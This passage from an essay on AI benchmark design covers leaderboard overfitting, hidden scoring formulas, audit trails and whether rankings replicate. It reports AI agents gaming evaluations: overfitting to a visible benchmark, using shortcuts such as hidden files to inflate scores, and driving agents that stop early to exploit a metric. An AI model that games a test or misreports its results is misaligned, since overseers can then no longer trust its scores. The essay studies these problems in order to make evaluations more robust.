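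The right step size is hard to guess, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test item and publishes the new score only if the average improvement exceeds one standard error. They ran this version on 1,785 submissions to the photo-quality contest. It produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's system, and the only change in the private top ten was a swap between sixth and eighth place. Entrants had hardly overfitted in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not that it helped.

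An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit on feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Extra accounts are common in some contests. In the industrial maintenance challenge, 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one username.

The Ladder protects a public score from overfitting, but a public score based on too few tasks can still mislead. That challenge's public and hidden phases each had 11 scenarios. The public leader in the execution track fell from 72.73 to 45.45, equivalent to going from eight scenarios to five. Across 13 teams, public and hidden execution scores had a correlation of −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. With so few teams, the true correlation could still be moderately positive,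 but there was little reason to give the public scores twice the weight of the hidden ones.

Telling an agent about a hidden test may also improve its work. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving an agent in a loop for a month to write a fast text-search program, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark. The program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on the visible benchmark. On a held-out benchmark, it didn't always finish, and when it did, it took about ten times as long as the rival. Luu then told the agent that its work would be judged on a hidden benchmark, and its gains carried over moderately well. This is only one informal trial, but the instruction is easy to add.

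### Hidden formulas

Hiding the data doesn't correct a flawed scoring rule, as CARLA's secret routes showed, so some organisers hide part of the rule. In the AICA Challenge's *Evaluation methodology*, the organisers of a contest for agents that attack simulated computer networks describe their scoring as essentially a black box. They also limit and delay submissions. They do this mainly to stop agents from optimising for the scoring algorithm, so that entrants focus on the goal.

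The organisers publish what counts towards the score but withhold the weights. An agent gains points for each correct step towards the goal. It loses points for failing to finish, misreporting its results, repeating itself, choosing actions that are bound to fail, and being detected or blocked. The more messages it sends, the lower its score.

Entrants therefore can't calculate which trade-offs are worth making. Suppose one agent sends 40 messages and is detected in one run out of ten, while another sends 100 and is never detected. Their builders can't tell which will score higher. The AICA Challenge suggests inferring the size of some penalties from an example agent's scores in different scenarios. If the score were a simple weighted sum of these seven quantities, seven sufficiently different runs would reveal every weight. Teams with more time to experiment would then have an advantage.

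A hidden formula also requires more trust in the organisers. Reinke and colleagues found that about 40% of the organisers they consulted had not published the complete ranking scheme before the contest. They also ranked the entries in 45 tasks from 2015 in 12 ways, using common measures and methods of averaging. In 93% of the tasks, changing the scheme could change the winner. An organiser who settles the formula after seeing the results could therefore often determine the winner, even unintentionally. Organisers could prevent this without revealing the formula early by depositing it with an outside party before the contest and publishing it afterwards.

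| | Hiding the data | Hiding the formula |
|---|---|---|
| What it makes harder | Copying or memorising answers | Calculating the most profitable strategy |
| What entrants can still do | Exploit a flawed rule | Learn the weights from repeated scores |
| What entrants lose | Detailed feedback on their mistakes | Knowledge of which trade-offs are worthwhile |
| What outsiders lose | The chance to inspect the tasks | The chance to check the rule and recompute results |

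Hiding the data is usually the better choice. The Tübingen team could show CARLA's organisers exactly what was wrong because the formula was public.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes a norm for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests assume, what precautions they took against leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the report would include a second score for those alone. The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently can't check. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI announced the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro without publishing its verdict on each task, which others would need to recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks.

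This trail describes the benchmark. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping records of each run: the task's specification, a log of the agent's actions, its submitted work, the grader's output and, where possible, a score for the same task without the shortcut. An auditor then has to establish that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but does not use it has not inflated its score. This test is stricter than Dreadnode's, which also counted fruitless searches as cheating.

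Publishing full logs would reveal the tasks to future models, so organisers may prefer to share the logs with an outside auditor or publish them only after retiring the tasks. Someone also has to act on what the logs show, which CARLA's organisers were slow to do.

### What a ranking can still establish

Moritz Hardt, co-inventor of the Ladder, has written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but argues that they have reliably identified better models. He writes that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of the models often does.

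His best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Koyejo cites a similar result in *Compass and certificate*, in which models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on a new set of ImageNet test images but kept almost exactly the same order.

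Hardt thinks this stability is weaker for language models. One reason is that some models have trained more on material resembling the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this may explain why one family of models seems better than another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. Without this step, according to Zhang (2026), rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks had an average agreement of 0.52, where 1 means the same order. If there are no ties, that means two benchmarks agree on average about 76% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. The extra training makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then measure a model's potential rather than the performance a customer would get today.

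When a benchmark ranks models by their average rank across tasks, adding a weak model can change which strong one comes first. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five, so A has the better average rank. Now add C, which comes last on those three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's ranks now add up to 9 and B's to 8, so B leads, although both models' scores are the same as before.

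Three of the earlier cases have enough data for a rough test of Hardt's view. Each row of this table compares every possible pair of entrants under two measures:

| Case | Measures | Same order | Reversed | Tied on one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, five models | Time horizon by tests and by maintainers | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 preview, seven agents | Levels completed and efficiency score | 13 | 7 | 1 |
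| Cybench, seven leading models | Passes and clean solves at baseline | 15 | 2 | 4 |

The rankings agree more often than they would by chance, and in every row the same entrant came first or joint first on both measures. That supports Hardt to some extent. But a third of the untied pairs in the first two rows are reversed, so these rankings are a poor guide for choosing between two particular agents. The groups are also small.

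The CARLA leaderboard is a harder case for Hardt. The best entries stopped after a set distance, so a new set of secret routes might well have ranked them in a similar order. In that case the result would have replicated even though the score still rewarded cars for stopping. Hardt's image-recognition evidence comes from new data for much the same task, so it doesn't show that a ranking would hold if entries were judged on the true objective instead of the reported score.

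Close rankings may not replicate even when the metric is sound. Blum and Hardt used the private data from the photo-quality contest to compare the leader of the public top ten with the other nine. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that the leader differed significantly only from eighth and ninth place. Luck also tends to raise the winner's score, and according to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), halving the expected excess takes about four times as many tasks. A developer who claims a record should therefore lead by more than this excess.

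Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to find out whether a model is improving, and as a certificate, to decide whether it is ready for use. A researcher misled about a model's progress usually loses some time, but wrongly certifying a model as ready can harm people who had no part in the testing. METR's results support this distinction. The same model did best in both the tests and the maintainers' reviews, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

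### Changing the metric midway

Correcting a flawed metric makes old and new results hard to compare. CARLA's organisers warned against comparing scores from before and after they changed the penalty. Researchers may keep using a flawed metric because it has more published results, as one team did when it went back to CARLA's first leaderboard. Changing a metric during a contest is also unfair to entrants who built their systems for the old one.

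Rescoring saved runs solves part of the problem. ARC Prize could apply its revised baseline to existing runs because it needed only the number of actions on each level. But rescoring can't show what an agent would have done under different incentives. If all its infractions are counted as vehicle collisions, CarLLaVA, which won the 2024 CARLA contest, would get about 8 points under the new rule for the drives it actually made. It would have earned about 13 by driving to the finish with the same rate of collisions. A fair comparison would require removing the stopping rule and running CarLLaVA again.

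Organisers can ease the transition by giving each rule a version number and reporting both scores for a while, as some CARLA researchers do. They should also audit the replacement before recommending it. OpenAI briefly recommended SWE-bench Pro, and anyone who followed that advice now has two sets of scores that can't be compared.
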